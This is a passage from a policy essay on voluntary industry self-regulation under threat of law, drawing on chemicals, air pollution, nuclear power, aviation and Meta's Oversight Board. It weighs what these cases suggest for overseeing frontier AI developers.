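Here C(B) is the cost of what the polluter promised, C(L) is the cost of what the law would require, and x(L) is what the polluter would spend on lobbying over the law. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the polluter gives to later costs. If δ is 0.6 for the firm in the invented example, the penalty of 30 counts as only 18, and the firm stops keeping its promise even though outsiders notice three quarters of breaches.

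Glachant concludes from this condition that the polluter will sign any agreement, however strict. It will comply if the target is cheap to meet and otherwise break the agreement, having at least delayed the law by signing.

When Glachant assumes that polluters always keep their word, a voluntary agreement is always better than the law, though never as good as what would be best for society. The polluter accepts a stricter target than the law would have set because it avoids the cost of lobbying. Without that assumption, the agreement can be better or worse than the law. An influential industry can weaken the law, which makes a voluntary agreement look better by comparison but also reduces the punishment for breaking it. Governments are therefore most tempted to accept promises from industries that would lose little by breaking them.

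Better detection can also discourage firms from making promises at all. The firm in the invented example did not expect the extra cost of 20. If it had, and had also expected outsiders to notice three quarters of breaches, it would have expected signing and complying to cost 60: 30 to start, 20 to continue and 10 for the remaining risk of a law. Doing nothing had an expected cost of 50, so the firm would have refused to sign. With poor detection, it could have signed and later stopped at an expected cost of 50, the same as refusing.

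A government that improves monitoring may therefore get fewer promises, but it can trust them more. To avoid getting fewer, it would also need to start with a stronger threat. If the law had initially had a 0.7 chance of passing, doing nothing would have cost the firm 70, so it would have signed and kept its promise at a cost of 60.

### When several firms share the blame

Now suppose five firms made the promise together. The law would cost each of them 100, and legislators judge the industry as a whole. If all five break the promise and someone notices, the chance of a law rises by 0.4. If only one does and is noticed, the chance rises by a fifth of that, 0.08. If outsiders notice three quarters of breaches, a firm that breaks the promise alone saves 20 and faces an expected penalty of 6, which would rise only to 8 if they noticed every breach.

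All five firms can make this calculation, and if they all break the promise, each faces an expected penalty of 30, which is more than the 20 it would have paid to keep it. They still have a reason to break it because a single breach costs the industry 30 but costs the firm responsible only 6, with the other four bearing the rest. If an overseer can identify that firm and the government can direct the whole sanction at it, its expected penalty returns to 30.

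A voluntary agreement can work even when every firm is penalized if the group misses its target. Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, give an example with two identical firms, each of which emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The government wants to cut total emissions from 20 units to 16 and will tax both firms $4 a unit if they miss the target. Under the tax, each firm would cut its emissions to 8 units and keep $64. If both cut to 8 voluntarily, each keeps $96. If only one cuts, it must go down to 6 units and keeps $84, while its rival still emits 10 units and keeps $100.

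Each firm would prefer to do nothing and let the other make the whole cut. But if one refuses, the other will make the cut alone, because it would then keep $84 rather than the $64 it would have under the tax. The firms meet the target wastefully, earning $184 between them before tax instead of the $192 they would have earned by splitting the work. With a stricter target of 12 units, a firm making the whole cut alone would keep $36, the same as under the tax, so both firms may refuse.

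Dawson and Segerson get a better result than the five-firm example because they assume a clear target and a tax that is certain to follow if the industry misses it. The last firm still cooperating therefore knows that it will trigger the tax if it stops. When legislators instead react to a general impression of an industry's conduct, no single firm's effort decides the outcome. Segerson and Miceli also find that free-riding can make an agreement less likely.

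Governments can sometimes base a threat on total harm even when they cannot tell who caused it. Segerson and Wu (2003), in *Voluntary Approaches to Nonpoint Pollution Control*, study a policy for diffuse farm pollution in which the government lets farmers try to meet an environmental goal voluntarily and threatens to tax them based on overall pollution if they miss it.

Suijs and Wielhouwer conclude that a government does not always need to persuade a whole industry, because a few market leaders may be enough to make regulation unnecessary. They also warn that self-regulation can fail when each firm waits for another to go first. In 2007 Harvey Pitt, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, told hedge funds that regulation was coming and that the only question was whether they or the government would write it. The funds failed to prevent government regulation, and both the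 United States and the European Union passed laws.

Relying on the leaders works for pollution because one firm's extra cuts can make up for another's neglect. This is much less true of AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon, because other developers' caution cannot undo the release of such a model.

### Threats in place of rules

A government that can get what it wants with a threat may be tempted to stop making rules. Segerson (2018), in *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation*, observes that threats raise issues that do not arise when firms cut pollution for market rewards or government payments. Legal scholars have mostly debated these issues as they apply to agencies, which can threaten to enforce an existing law or write a new rule under it.

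In *Agency Threats*, Wu (2011) defended such threats for industries that are changing quickly, where the facts are unclear. An agency that makes a rule too early may be guessing, and the rule may last for years. If the agency waits, the industry will settle its habits and business models without anyone representing the public. An agency can make a threat quickly and, Wu argued, can usually retract it if it proves mistaken. Wu thought informal methods were much harder to justify in a settled industry.

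Brito, in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that agencies have other options. They can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or begin writing a rule and stop if they find that they don't need it. Brito also argued that an official who knows too little to write a good rule knows too little to make a good threat. Officials also find it hard to retract a threat because they have a reputation to protect.

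One of Wu's examples shows what worried Brito. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), used a speech to ask the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including people's freedom to use the applications they chose. The FCC then investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. In less than a month the company signed a settlement and paid $15,000, without admitting wrongdoing or conceding that the FCC had any authority in the matter. In 2010 a federal court ruled that the FCC had no jurisdiction to take similar action against Comcast, a much larger company, over its internet service.

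Brito's best argument is that American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the result in court, and a threat lets them skip all of that. Comcast could afford to test whether the FCC was within its powers, but Madison River settled. Wu answered that companies can ignore a threat, but threats would be pointless if companies generally did. Threats are also difficult to challenge in court. Brito notes that when companies sued over warning letters from the Food and Drug Administration, the agency argued that the disputes were not yet ready for a judge.

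Wu acknowledged that agencies could abuse threats and listed uses they should avoid, including getting around limits set by Congress. Brito pointed out that the FCC appeared to have used a threat this way in the case Wu admired, and that Wu had named nobody to enforce the list.

Brito's longest example is a single anecdote about Buckyballs, sets of small, powerful magnets that a Brooklyn company began selling as a desk toy in 2009. Children swallowed magnets of this kind and suffered blocked intestines. The company had labelled its sets for ages 13 and up, but a few months later a new safety standard set the minimum age at 14. When the Consumer Product Safety Commission raised the discrepancy in 2010, the company changed its labels, added warnings and cooperated in a voluntary recall. According to Brito, the agency's threats still drove it out of business. So a firm may comply and still gain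 nothing. But the hazard to children was serious, and a formal ban might also have closed the company. The agency would first have had to justify that ban in public.

Brito's preferred alternatives are also closer to threats than they look. Álvarez Ugarte counts hearings, studies and requests for information among the ways officials pressure companies, because a company that receives such a request can guess what may follow. The main advantage of an open inquiry is that other people can see it and respond.

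### Threats without a majority

The complaint that officials exceed their powers has less force against legislators, who may pass any law the constitution allows. Halfteck objects that threats let them avoid the checks on lawmaking. A bill needs a majority, the president can veto it and courts can strike down the resulting law. A legislator who gets an industry to change its conduct by threatening a bill avoids all three checks.

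This objection is only partly right, because a firm acts on its own estimate of whether a bill would pass. A company that is sure a bill would fail has no reason to obey its sponsor. But companies can't know how a vote would go, and one that puts the chance of passage at 0.5 will respond the same way whether or not the bill would have passed. Legislators can also put pressure on companies without passing laws. A hearing takes up a chief executive's time and causes embarrassment even if no bill follows.

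The history of SOPA and PIPA, two American bills against online piracy, gives Halfteck some support. Both failed in Congress, but major internet companies later voluntarily adopted some of the bills' provisions, in what a scholar cited by Álvarez Ugarte called "secret handshake deals". The opponents who had publicly defeated the bills had no vote on these deals.

Halfteck accepts that in complicated industries threats can control conduct better than laws, but concludes in the 2006 article that the long-run damage to constitutional government, and eventually to investment and growth, always outweighs the benefits. Damage like this is extremely hard to measure, and a list of the safeguards that threats avoid is not enough to support such an absolute conclusion. In a 2008 version, which Álvarez Ugarte quotes, Halfteck writes that bargaining under a threat "may result in superior regulatory measures".

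Halfteck proposed an alternative that would keep some of the pressure but require legislators to vote. They would pass a law aimed at an outcome or a risk, delay its effective date, and let it expire under certain conditions. An industry that achieved the outcome in time could presumably avoid the law's burdens. Firms would know the penalty in advance instead of guessing how legislators might react to a breach, and opponents of the law would have had a chance to argue against it.

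### Pressure in private and the line American courts draw

Álvarez Ugarte defines a regulatory threat broadly, as any statement or action in which an official expresses or implies a wish for someone they have power over to act differently. A threat can be public or private, and formal or informal. Outsiders are least likely to learn of threats that are both private and informal.

A lawsuit gave an unusual view of this kind of pressure. Two states and several individuals accused the Biden administration of pushing social media companies to suppress posts, many of them about Covid-19, and a court ordered the release of internal messages. Álvarez Ugarte sorted 92 events from 2021 that the trial judge had described. Nearly three quarters took place in private, through 51 emails, 14 meetings and 2 calls, and another 23 were public announcements.

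The public and private events were connected. In July 2021 a White House official sent Facebook an angry email, and two days later President Biden said that platforms were "killing people". Company officials then asked privately how to get back into the White House's good graces. Anyone following the news would have seen the president's remark but not the messages before and after it.

The count comes from one dispute, and from a judge who was looking for evidence of coercion. Critics have called the judge's account of the facts misleading. The proportion of private contacts may well differ in other cases. Still, Álvarez Ugarte notes that records from a lawsuit fifty years earlier, over pressure on broadcasters to set aside hours for family viewing, also suggest that most such communication happens in private.

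When speech is at stake, American courts let officials persuade companies but not coerce them. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent book distributors letters listing titles it considered unfit for the young and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had not banned the books, but distributors took the letters as threats and stopped selling them.

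The Court applied the same principle in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that New York's financial regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. The Court let the claim go ahead. It said officials may criticise beliefs forcefully to win others over, but may not use the state's power to punish or suppress views they dislike.

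In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Supreme Court case over the removal of Covid-19 posts, the challengers lost. A majority found that they had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' conduct and the harm they complained of. The platforms had their own reasons for removing posts, and the Court did not rule on whether the officials had coerced them. Companies seldom sue on behalf of their users, and users rarely know that an official has intervened. Álvarez Ugarte therefore considers the American rule against official coercion hard to enforce. He also finds it somewhat artificial, since even a polite request from an official carries the state's power.

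These cases concern speech, which limits how far they apply to safety rules. The First Amendment restricts what the government can do about a lawful post, so officials who pressure a company to remove one may be getting a result they could not legally require. But a legislator who tells a company to test its products or face a bill that requires testing is usually threatening something the legislature could lawfully do. Álvarez Ugarte reports that courts in Europe and Latin America have not treated the legality of regulatory threats as a problem.

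Álvarez Ugarte proposes that officials and companies keep records of their contacts and disclose them regularly, especially when the contacts could affect other people's rights. The rules would have to cover officials' private communications, because existing freedom-of-information laws often miss these or are easy to evade. Some officials would no doubt write less down. But disclosure would also help outsiders such as campaigners and rivals hold companies to their word, because they cannot report a broken promise unless they know the company made it.

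## What happened in chemicals, air pollution, nuclear power and aviation

Economists' models suggest that firms neglect a promise when nobody is likely to notice or punish a breach. In the 1990s, the American chemical industry provided something close to a test of this when it adopted a large self-regulation programme with no outside checks and no real penalties. Federal law separately required plants to report their toxic emissions every year, so researchers could compare the emissions of companies that had joined the programme with those of companies that had not.

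### Chemicals: a promise without checks

The chemical industry launched its Responsible Care programme in October 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and during the 1980s the share of the public with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) explains that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so careful companies suffered for the conduct of careless ones. Nash reviewed the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that associations have imposed them only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

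The Chemical Manufacturers Association (later the American Chemistry Council) required all its members to take part. They accepted more than 100 management practices but set their own targets. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large, and a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year. The association had never expelled a member for falling short, and a member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law often restricts the penalties that competitors can impose on one another.

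King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a plant would normally emit each year for its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that level. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

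Members' scores improved by 0.045 less per year than those of otherwise similar non-members, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That comparison can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The evidence that membership slowed improvement is therefore fairly weak, but there is no sign that it sped improvement up.

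Compared with the years before the programme, non-members' annual rate of cutting emissions rose by about 11 percentage points after 1989, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto the companies that had not joined. Membership could also work as a "smoke screen", because it made careless companies harder to tell from careful ones. Members tended to be larger and better known, but also dirtier than other companies of their size and type.

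The study has weaknesses. Members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully, and the statistical models explain little of why some companies improved faster than others. King and Lenox also measured emissions, not accidents. Members' plants seem to have had fewer accidents than comparable plants in the programme's first decade or so, though the estimated difference varies widely with the statistical method. This would make sense, because an explosion destroys a company's own plant and may kill its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people.

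### What certification added

The programme eventually got the outside checks its critics wanted. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (The Duke Chronicle, 2002) reported that the association was replacing its old codes with a modernised management system and had added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 the association required outside certification of every member. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that said his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme "achieve its promise".

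Later research gives little reason to think that certification reduced emissions or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared emissions from members' plants with those from other chemical plants before and after certification began, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It found no statistically discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison for the likelihood and severity of accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

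Accidents are rare, so a study of this size could miss a modest improvement. Certification may also have helped at some plants even if the average doesn't show it. But two studies that measured different outcomes agree, and their result casts some doubt on the idea that an outside check is enough by itself.

A likely explanation is that the certifiers checked whether a company had a system for setting targets, not whether the targets were strict. Responsible Care had always prescribed procedures and let companies set their own pollution levels. Who pays the certifier may also matter, as it did in an experiment with pollution auditors in India.

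The American Chemistry Council still points to its audits, which nearly 1,200 facilities undergo, according to its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024). It reports that members' emissions of sulphur oxides have fallen 45% since 2017, while hazardous air pollutants have risen 2% and the number of facilities reporting them has risen 14%. The figures include no comparison with non-members, so they do not show whether members improved faster than other firms. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996, so members could report large reductions in that period even if they improved no faster than non-members.

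### Air pollution: inspections and explicit threats

A disaster pushed the chemical industry into its programme. Governments can also push firms into voluntary programmes by threatening stricter regulation, as Vidovic and Khanna (2011) note of agencies in Japan and Europe. On a simple reading of the shadow of hierarchy, firms should behave better when the threat is more explicit.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) examined which industrial plants kept a promise to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to police themselves. They studied American plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had made that promise. The EPA's Audit Policy encourages such promises by reducing penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations.

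Plants were more likely to keep a promise to regulate themselves if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor record of obeying the law.

The finding about inspections matches what the economists' models predict. It also suggests that self-policing cannot replace government inspection, although one of the main reasons governments like self-policing is that it saves money on inspections.

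The finding about threats is harder to explain. Short and Toffel argue that enforcement can undermine a firm's own sense that it ought to obey. A manager who volunteers to look for violations may come to see this as part of the job, while one who does it to placate the EPA may stop once the agency seems satisfied. A simpler explanation is that plants that make the promise without being threatened mostly meant to improve already, while a threat also draws promises from plants that only want the threat to go away.

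Under the second explanation, threats could do good even if they lower the share of promises that firms keep. Suppose 20 out of 100 plants volunteer without a threat, and 16 of them keep their promises. A threat leads another 60 to volunteer, and 24 of those keep their promises. The share of promises kept falls from 80% to 50%, but the number kept rises from 16 to 40. A government deciding whether to threaten an industry needs to know both the share and the number.

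Short and Toffel could not assign inspections and threats at random, because the EPA chooses which plants to inspect and threaten. It may threaten plants that it already has reason to distrust, and a plant's past record captures some of this distrust but probably not all. The EPA was also threatening to enforce an existing law, whereas the PVC and paper industries that Héritier and Eckert studied feared a law that might never pass.

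Responsible Care attracted companies that were dirtier than their peers, and Short and Toffel found that plants with a history of violations were the least likely to follow through on their commitments. Self-regulation therefore seems least effective at the firms that most need to change. The Criminology Research Council's *Policing pollution*, an Australian study of Responsible Care, raised the possibility that most firms will comply voluntarily only if someone forces the minority of free-riders to comply too.

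### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, American nuclear operators responded by setting up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that inspects its members' plants. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all the operators. One executive said "we sink or swim together" (Claims Journal, 2010), and the title of Rees's (1994) history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, describes the same position.

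INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff on loan from other operators. They know where problems are likely to be hidden at a badly run plant, and they take what they learn back to their own plants. A nuclear consultant told E&E News, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that the reviews go "well beyond" those of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

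Each plant then receives a numerical grade. Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists these grades among the reasons INPO works, along with tough language, pressure from the rest of the industry and the engagement of chief executives. At INPO's meetings, chief executives must explain to their peers what they have done about their plants' problems. Responsible Care also relied on embarrassment, but its members assessed themselves, so a company with something to hide could largely avoid being embarrassed.

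American nuclear operators insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) still relies mostly on peer pressure, but its inspections now inform the insurer's decisions about coverage and premiums. Because the operators own the insurer, they would all help pay for an accident at the worst-run plant, which gives them a reason to want accurate inspection grades.

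If none of this works, INPO can go to the government. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees called the agency a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The threat seems to have been useful partly because INPO seldom used it. Operators could be candid because inspectors normally kept their findings confidential, but they knew this confidentiality had limits.

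INPO is also hard to evaluate because its grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with a plant's later record. And because INPO covers the whole industry, there are no non-members to compare with its members, as there were for Responsible Care. The NRC was also changing its own approach after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the improvement in safety came from INPO. Rees's detailed case history can show how peer pressure worked but not how many accidents it prevented. Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, count INPO's monitoring and incentives as one of several reasons why the nuclear industry managed risk better than finance did.

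Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw four lessons for AI developers from nuclear power and four from aviation, and conclude that industry bodies have been key to improving safety in both. Their sources are official documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories, so their work has the same limits as Rees's. It is good evidence that industry bodies can be useful, but it can't separate the bodies' effect from that of the regulators behind them.

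### Aviation: reporting mistakes before they cause crashes

Flying was already safe in the 1990s, but according to the National Academies' *Recommended Safety Management Process*, the accident rate per departure had improved only slightly in 20 years, while air travel was growing by about 5% a year. If flights had kept growing at that pace and the accident rate had stayed flat, the number of accidents would have doubled in about 14 years.

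The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the industry responded by setting up the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. They had learned mostly from investigating crashes, and as crashes became rarer, there was less to learn from. The new body looked for warning signs in data from ordinary flights and in reports from pilots, mechanics, flight attendants and air traffic controllers. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* explains that some of these reports came through partnerships between the FAA, an airline and sometimes a union. A pilot who admits a mistake takes a risk, and a union can help make sure the airline does not misuse the admission.

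The trade magazine ISHN, in *Workplaces can learn from commercial aviation*, reports that commercial aviation's fatality rate fell by more than 80% in less than ten years. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) reports a 95% fall in deaths per 100 million passengers over 20 years. These are before-and-after comparisons, so they may also reflect improvements in aircraft, training and warning systems during those years. A single large crash can also change such a figure substantially. The FAA was also reporting on a programme it had helped to run.

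Airlines joined the programme voluntarily, but the FAA's part in it makes the programme closer to co-regulation than to self-regulation. Because the agency was already looking at much of the data, it did not have to wait for a failure and then threaten the industry. This works only if the agency stays independent of the firms it works with. In 2008 an outside review of the FAA made 13 recommendations on its voluntary disclosure programmes and culture (described in Flight Safety Foundation, 2008).

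Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes happened abroad, so the American fatality figures do not include them. Boeing had agreed to adopt a safety management system in 2015 as part of a settlement with the FAA. After the crashes, a statement to the Senate Commerce Committee called for a system "with teeth". The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* describes a survey in late 2019 in which FAA staff reported that "external pressure from industry is strong".

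Voluntary reporting worked best where firms had a commercial reason to cooperate, as the paper industry had when it promised to recycle more. Airlines and the FAA both wanted to know about pilots' mistakes, which usually cost little to fix, whereas delaying a new aircraft can cost a manufacturer billions.

### How far AI meets the same conditions

Researchers have begun to apply these examples to AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews their work and calls the part on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" about building on proven frameworks. But the frameworks that worked best had advantages that AI developers only partly share.

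Few companies build the most capable AI models, far fewer than the 130 that belonged to Responsible Care in 1990. This should make it easier for them to agree on rules and notice when one company breaks them. But Rees found that INPO benefited from government regulation that reduced competition between operators, so a utility in Ohio lost nothing by telling one in Georgia how to maintain a valve. An AI developer that explains a safeguard in detail may reveal how its model works, and one that delays a model may lose customers. Developers in other countries may also refuse to join a self-regulatory program.

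A shared reputation gives AI developers some reason to watch one another. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that they face risks like those of Three Mile Island, which are rare, catastrophic and likely to attract enormous publicity when the public is already pessimistic about AI. But the chemical industry had a shared reputation too, and Bhopal led companies to start a programme without making them reduce pollution faster. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing what people think of the industry instead of what the industry does.

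An AI accident might not hurt every developer, either. If the public blamed one company, its rivals might gain customers. Some accidents could also cost more than the responsible company could pay. Reddy's essay on insurance and AI describes how this problem arose for nuclear power. A company worth $50 billion loses everything in an accident that does $50 billion of damage, and it loses no more if the damage is $500 billion. It therefore has no financial reason to pay for a safeguard that would only reduce the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion. A mutual insurer can spread some of the cost, but it too can run out of money.

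AI differs most from nuclear power in lacking a comparable regulator. The NRC has inspectors who understand reactors, and it can order a reactor to shut down. No American agency licenses AI models in this way, so an industry body that discovered a dangerous developer would have no comparable regulator to tell. Creating an agency would not solve this permanently, because a regulator's independence can be weakened. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Importance of an Independent Nuclear Safety Regulator* (2026) reports that events over the previous year had challenged the NRC's independence, and suggests that INPO could publicly support a strong regulator. INPO has good reason to do so, because operators would take its private warnings less seriously if they stopped fearing the NRC.

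Measuring safety may be the hardest condition to meet. Airlines can count deaths per passenger, and chemical plants can report pounds of each chemical. Even so, King and Lenox had to combine several sources to compare plants fairly, and they warned that in many industries "an investigation such as ours would be almost impossible". AI developers have no agreed equivalent, as METR's uncertainty about Anthropic's threshold illustrates. Counting past catastrophes doesn't measure safety either, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon may cause no harm until somebody uses it for that. Responsible Care's certifiers could confirm that a company had a management system. An inspector could similarly confirm that an AI developer had run the tests it promised, but still not know whether its models were getting safer.

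## Online platforms: oversight boards, codes of practice and audits

Outsiders began checking how online platforms govern themselves before they began checking AI developers. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, pays for a board that can overrule it on individual posts. The European Commission persuaded platforms to sign a code on disinformation and later attached the code to a law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive business practices, ordered Facebook to hire an outsider to assess its privacy controls.

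### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) announced the Oversight Board in 2018, while it was being criticized over privacy, hate speech and the seemingly arbitrary removal of posts. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can also refer cases (Oversight Board, 2024). The Board decides which cases to hear. Under its bylaws, a committee of members sets the selection criteria, such as a case's importance and its value as a precedent, and a majority of the full Board can override the committee (Oversight Board, 2025).

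Members of the Oversight Board assess whether Meta followed its own policies, its stated values and its human rights commitments. Their ruling on whether a post stays up binds Meta unless complying would break the law. Meta sometimes reverses its decision after the Board selects a case but before it rules, and the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* has a separate category for these cases.

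The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules and to how Meta enforces them. Meta can reject these recommendations but must respond publicly within 60 days. The Board's data team tracks what Meta does with the recommendations and publishes the results separately from Meta's own reports, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

A recommendation can affect far more posts than a ruling. Meta used to remove posts that put the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", near the name of a person or group it considered dangerous. No other single word led to more removals. After Meta adopted most of the Board's advice on this rule, the Board's staff counted 19.5% more daily posts that contained the word and had over 50,000 views. This suggests that the change had an effect, although a before-and-after count can't rule out other causes,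 such as events in the news, and doesn't show how many of the extra posts praised terrorists.

### How much of the advice Meta takes

By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, write in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations "either whole or in part", by the Board's count. Turner (2026) reports in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that Meta had answered 326 recommendations by the end of 2025.

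The share depends heavily on what counts as adoption. The Board's five-year review describes the 75% simply as implemented. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a similar figure, 74% of 317, but that includes work still in progress and work that Meta said it was already doing. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* gives a higher figure, 80% of the 326, or about 261 recommendations, which covers those that Meta has committed to implementing and those whose feasibility it has only agreed to explore. If Meta was already doing what the Board recommended, the recommendation did not change its conduct, so all these figures probably overstate the Board's influence.

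They also treat every recommendation as equally important. After Brazil's presidential election in October 2022, the Board called on Meta to build a framework for measuring how well it protects elections and to share the metrics. Four years later, the Oversight Board (2026) complained that Meta still had no public metrics showing how effective its enforcement was. Meta had just removed an Instagram account belonging to the American "No Kings" protest movement ahead of the midterm elections, and had wrongly restricted the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, during an election campaign. Without the metrics, nobody outside Meta can tell whether these were rare mistakes. The Board could restore a post but could only repeat its request for the metrics.

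### Who chooses the members and who pays them

A trust holds the Board's money, and a company that the trust owns employs the staff and signs contracts with the members. Facebook promised in *Establishing Structure and Governance for an Independent Oversight Board* (2019) to pick only a small group of initial members, who would then help choose others. Existing members now vote on candidates, and the managers of the trust's company formally appoint the winners. Members serve three-year terms, for at most nine years. Removing a member requires a breach of the code of conduct, a two-thirds vote of the Board, and approval from both the managers and the trustees.

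Meta therefore can't dismiss a member over an unwelcome ruling. Its influence was greatest at the start, when it also selected the individual trustees, according to Lawfare. The managers can still demote a Board co-chair without a vote of the members, but the co-chairs are now managers themselves, and a demoted co-chair stays on the Board.

The Board's funding is a more serious problem. Meta put $130 million into the trust in 2019 and later irrevocably promised another $150 million, according to the Oversight Board's announcement. *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that the Board has received over $280 million. That comes to about $1.4 million for each binding decision, though the money has also paid for the Board's policy work.

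In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported that Meta had told Board members it might stop funding the Board after 2028. Meta had already cut the Board's funding significantly that year and was referring cases more slowly. The following month, Board co-chair Carozza announced in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* that the Board would have enough money to continue through 2028 and that Meta would keep referring difficult cases. Rooprai (2026), in *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, notes that the Board did not disclose the amount.

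A company that funds its overseer through an irrevocable trust can't take the money back after a decision it dislikes. But it can decline to add more, so an overseer that depends on renewed funding has a reason to avoid offending it. Meta's Oversight Board does not appear to have stopped criticising the company, however. In January 2025 Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as immigration, and three months later the Board publicly rebuked it for acting hastily.

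Meta had made those changes without asking the Board. Engadget's *Civil society groups urge Meta's Oversight Board to resign in protest* reported that a coalition of more than 250 campaigners, fact-checkers and others had urged the members to resign. The coalition had a point about the limits of the arrangement, since Meta can change the policies against which the Board judges it. Human rights law gives the members a standard that Meta can't rewrite, but states wrote that law for governments, and the Board concedes that applying it to a company takes "interpretation and imagination".

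### The argument for copying the Board in AI

Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI developers need similar oversight because legislation is necessary but too slow. They would give each overseer irrevocable funding, members who serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause, power to make some binding decisions, and a duty to publish its reasons. They compare this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose governing agreement is not public and whose trustees serve for only a year. In October the Oversight Board made its own appeal to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

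The Board's members have a stake in this argument. Tolomia reports that the Board has sought to work with AI companies, which would require changes to its legal documents, and that Meta has not moved forward with the idea. The Board may need another source of money, and Meta can delay the search. No other social media platform has adopted the model, although the Board had hoped that some would.

Some supporters accept that company funding is a weakness. In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Board calls it a blueprint for AI but proposes an industry-wide fund instead of funding by a single company. The essay also calls for an overseer that can act before harm occurs, because reviewing individual cases afterwards would be too slow for AI.

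Restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, and the Oversight Board can correct a wrongful removal weeks later, though the post may no longer be timely. An AI developer that obeyed an order to hold back a model might lose months of revenue. If it refused and the model caused a catastrophe, no later ruling could undo the harm. Meta's compliance with more than 200 decisions that cost it little is therefore weak evidence that an AI developer would obey an order that cost it far more.

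### The EU code on disinformation

In April 2018 the European Commission asked platforms to write a code of practice on disinformation and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were unsatisfactory. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed that autumn, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. As in the plastics and paper industries that Héritier and Eckert studied, firms made voluntary commitments after regulators threatened to legislate. Signatories promised, among other things, to cut off advertising money to sites that spread disinformation, to label political advertisements and to act against fake accounts. They reported on their own progress, and nobody could fine them for falling short.

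The Commission assessed the code in September 2020 and found that signatories applied it unevenly and lacked common indicators, and that researchers could not get the data they needed to check the companies' reports. It attributed several of these faults to self-regulation itself. Three months later it proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on how platforms handle illegal content and other risks.

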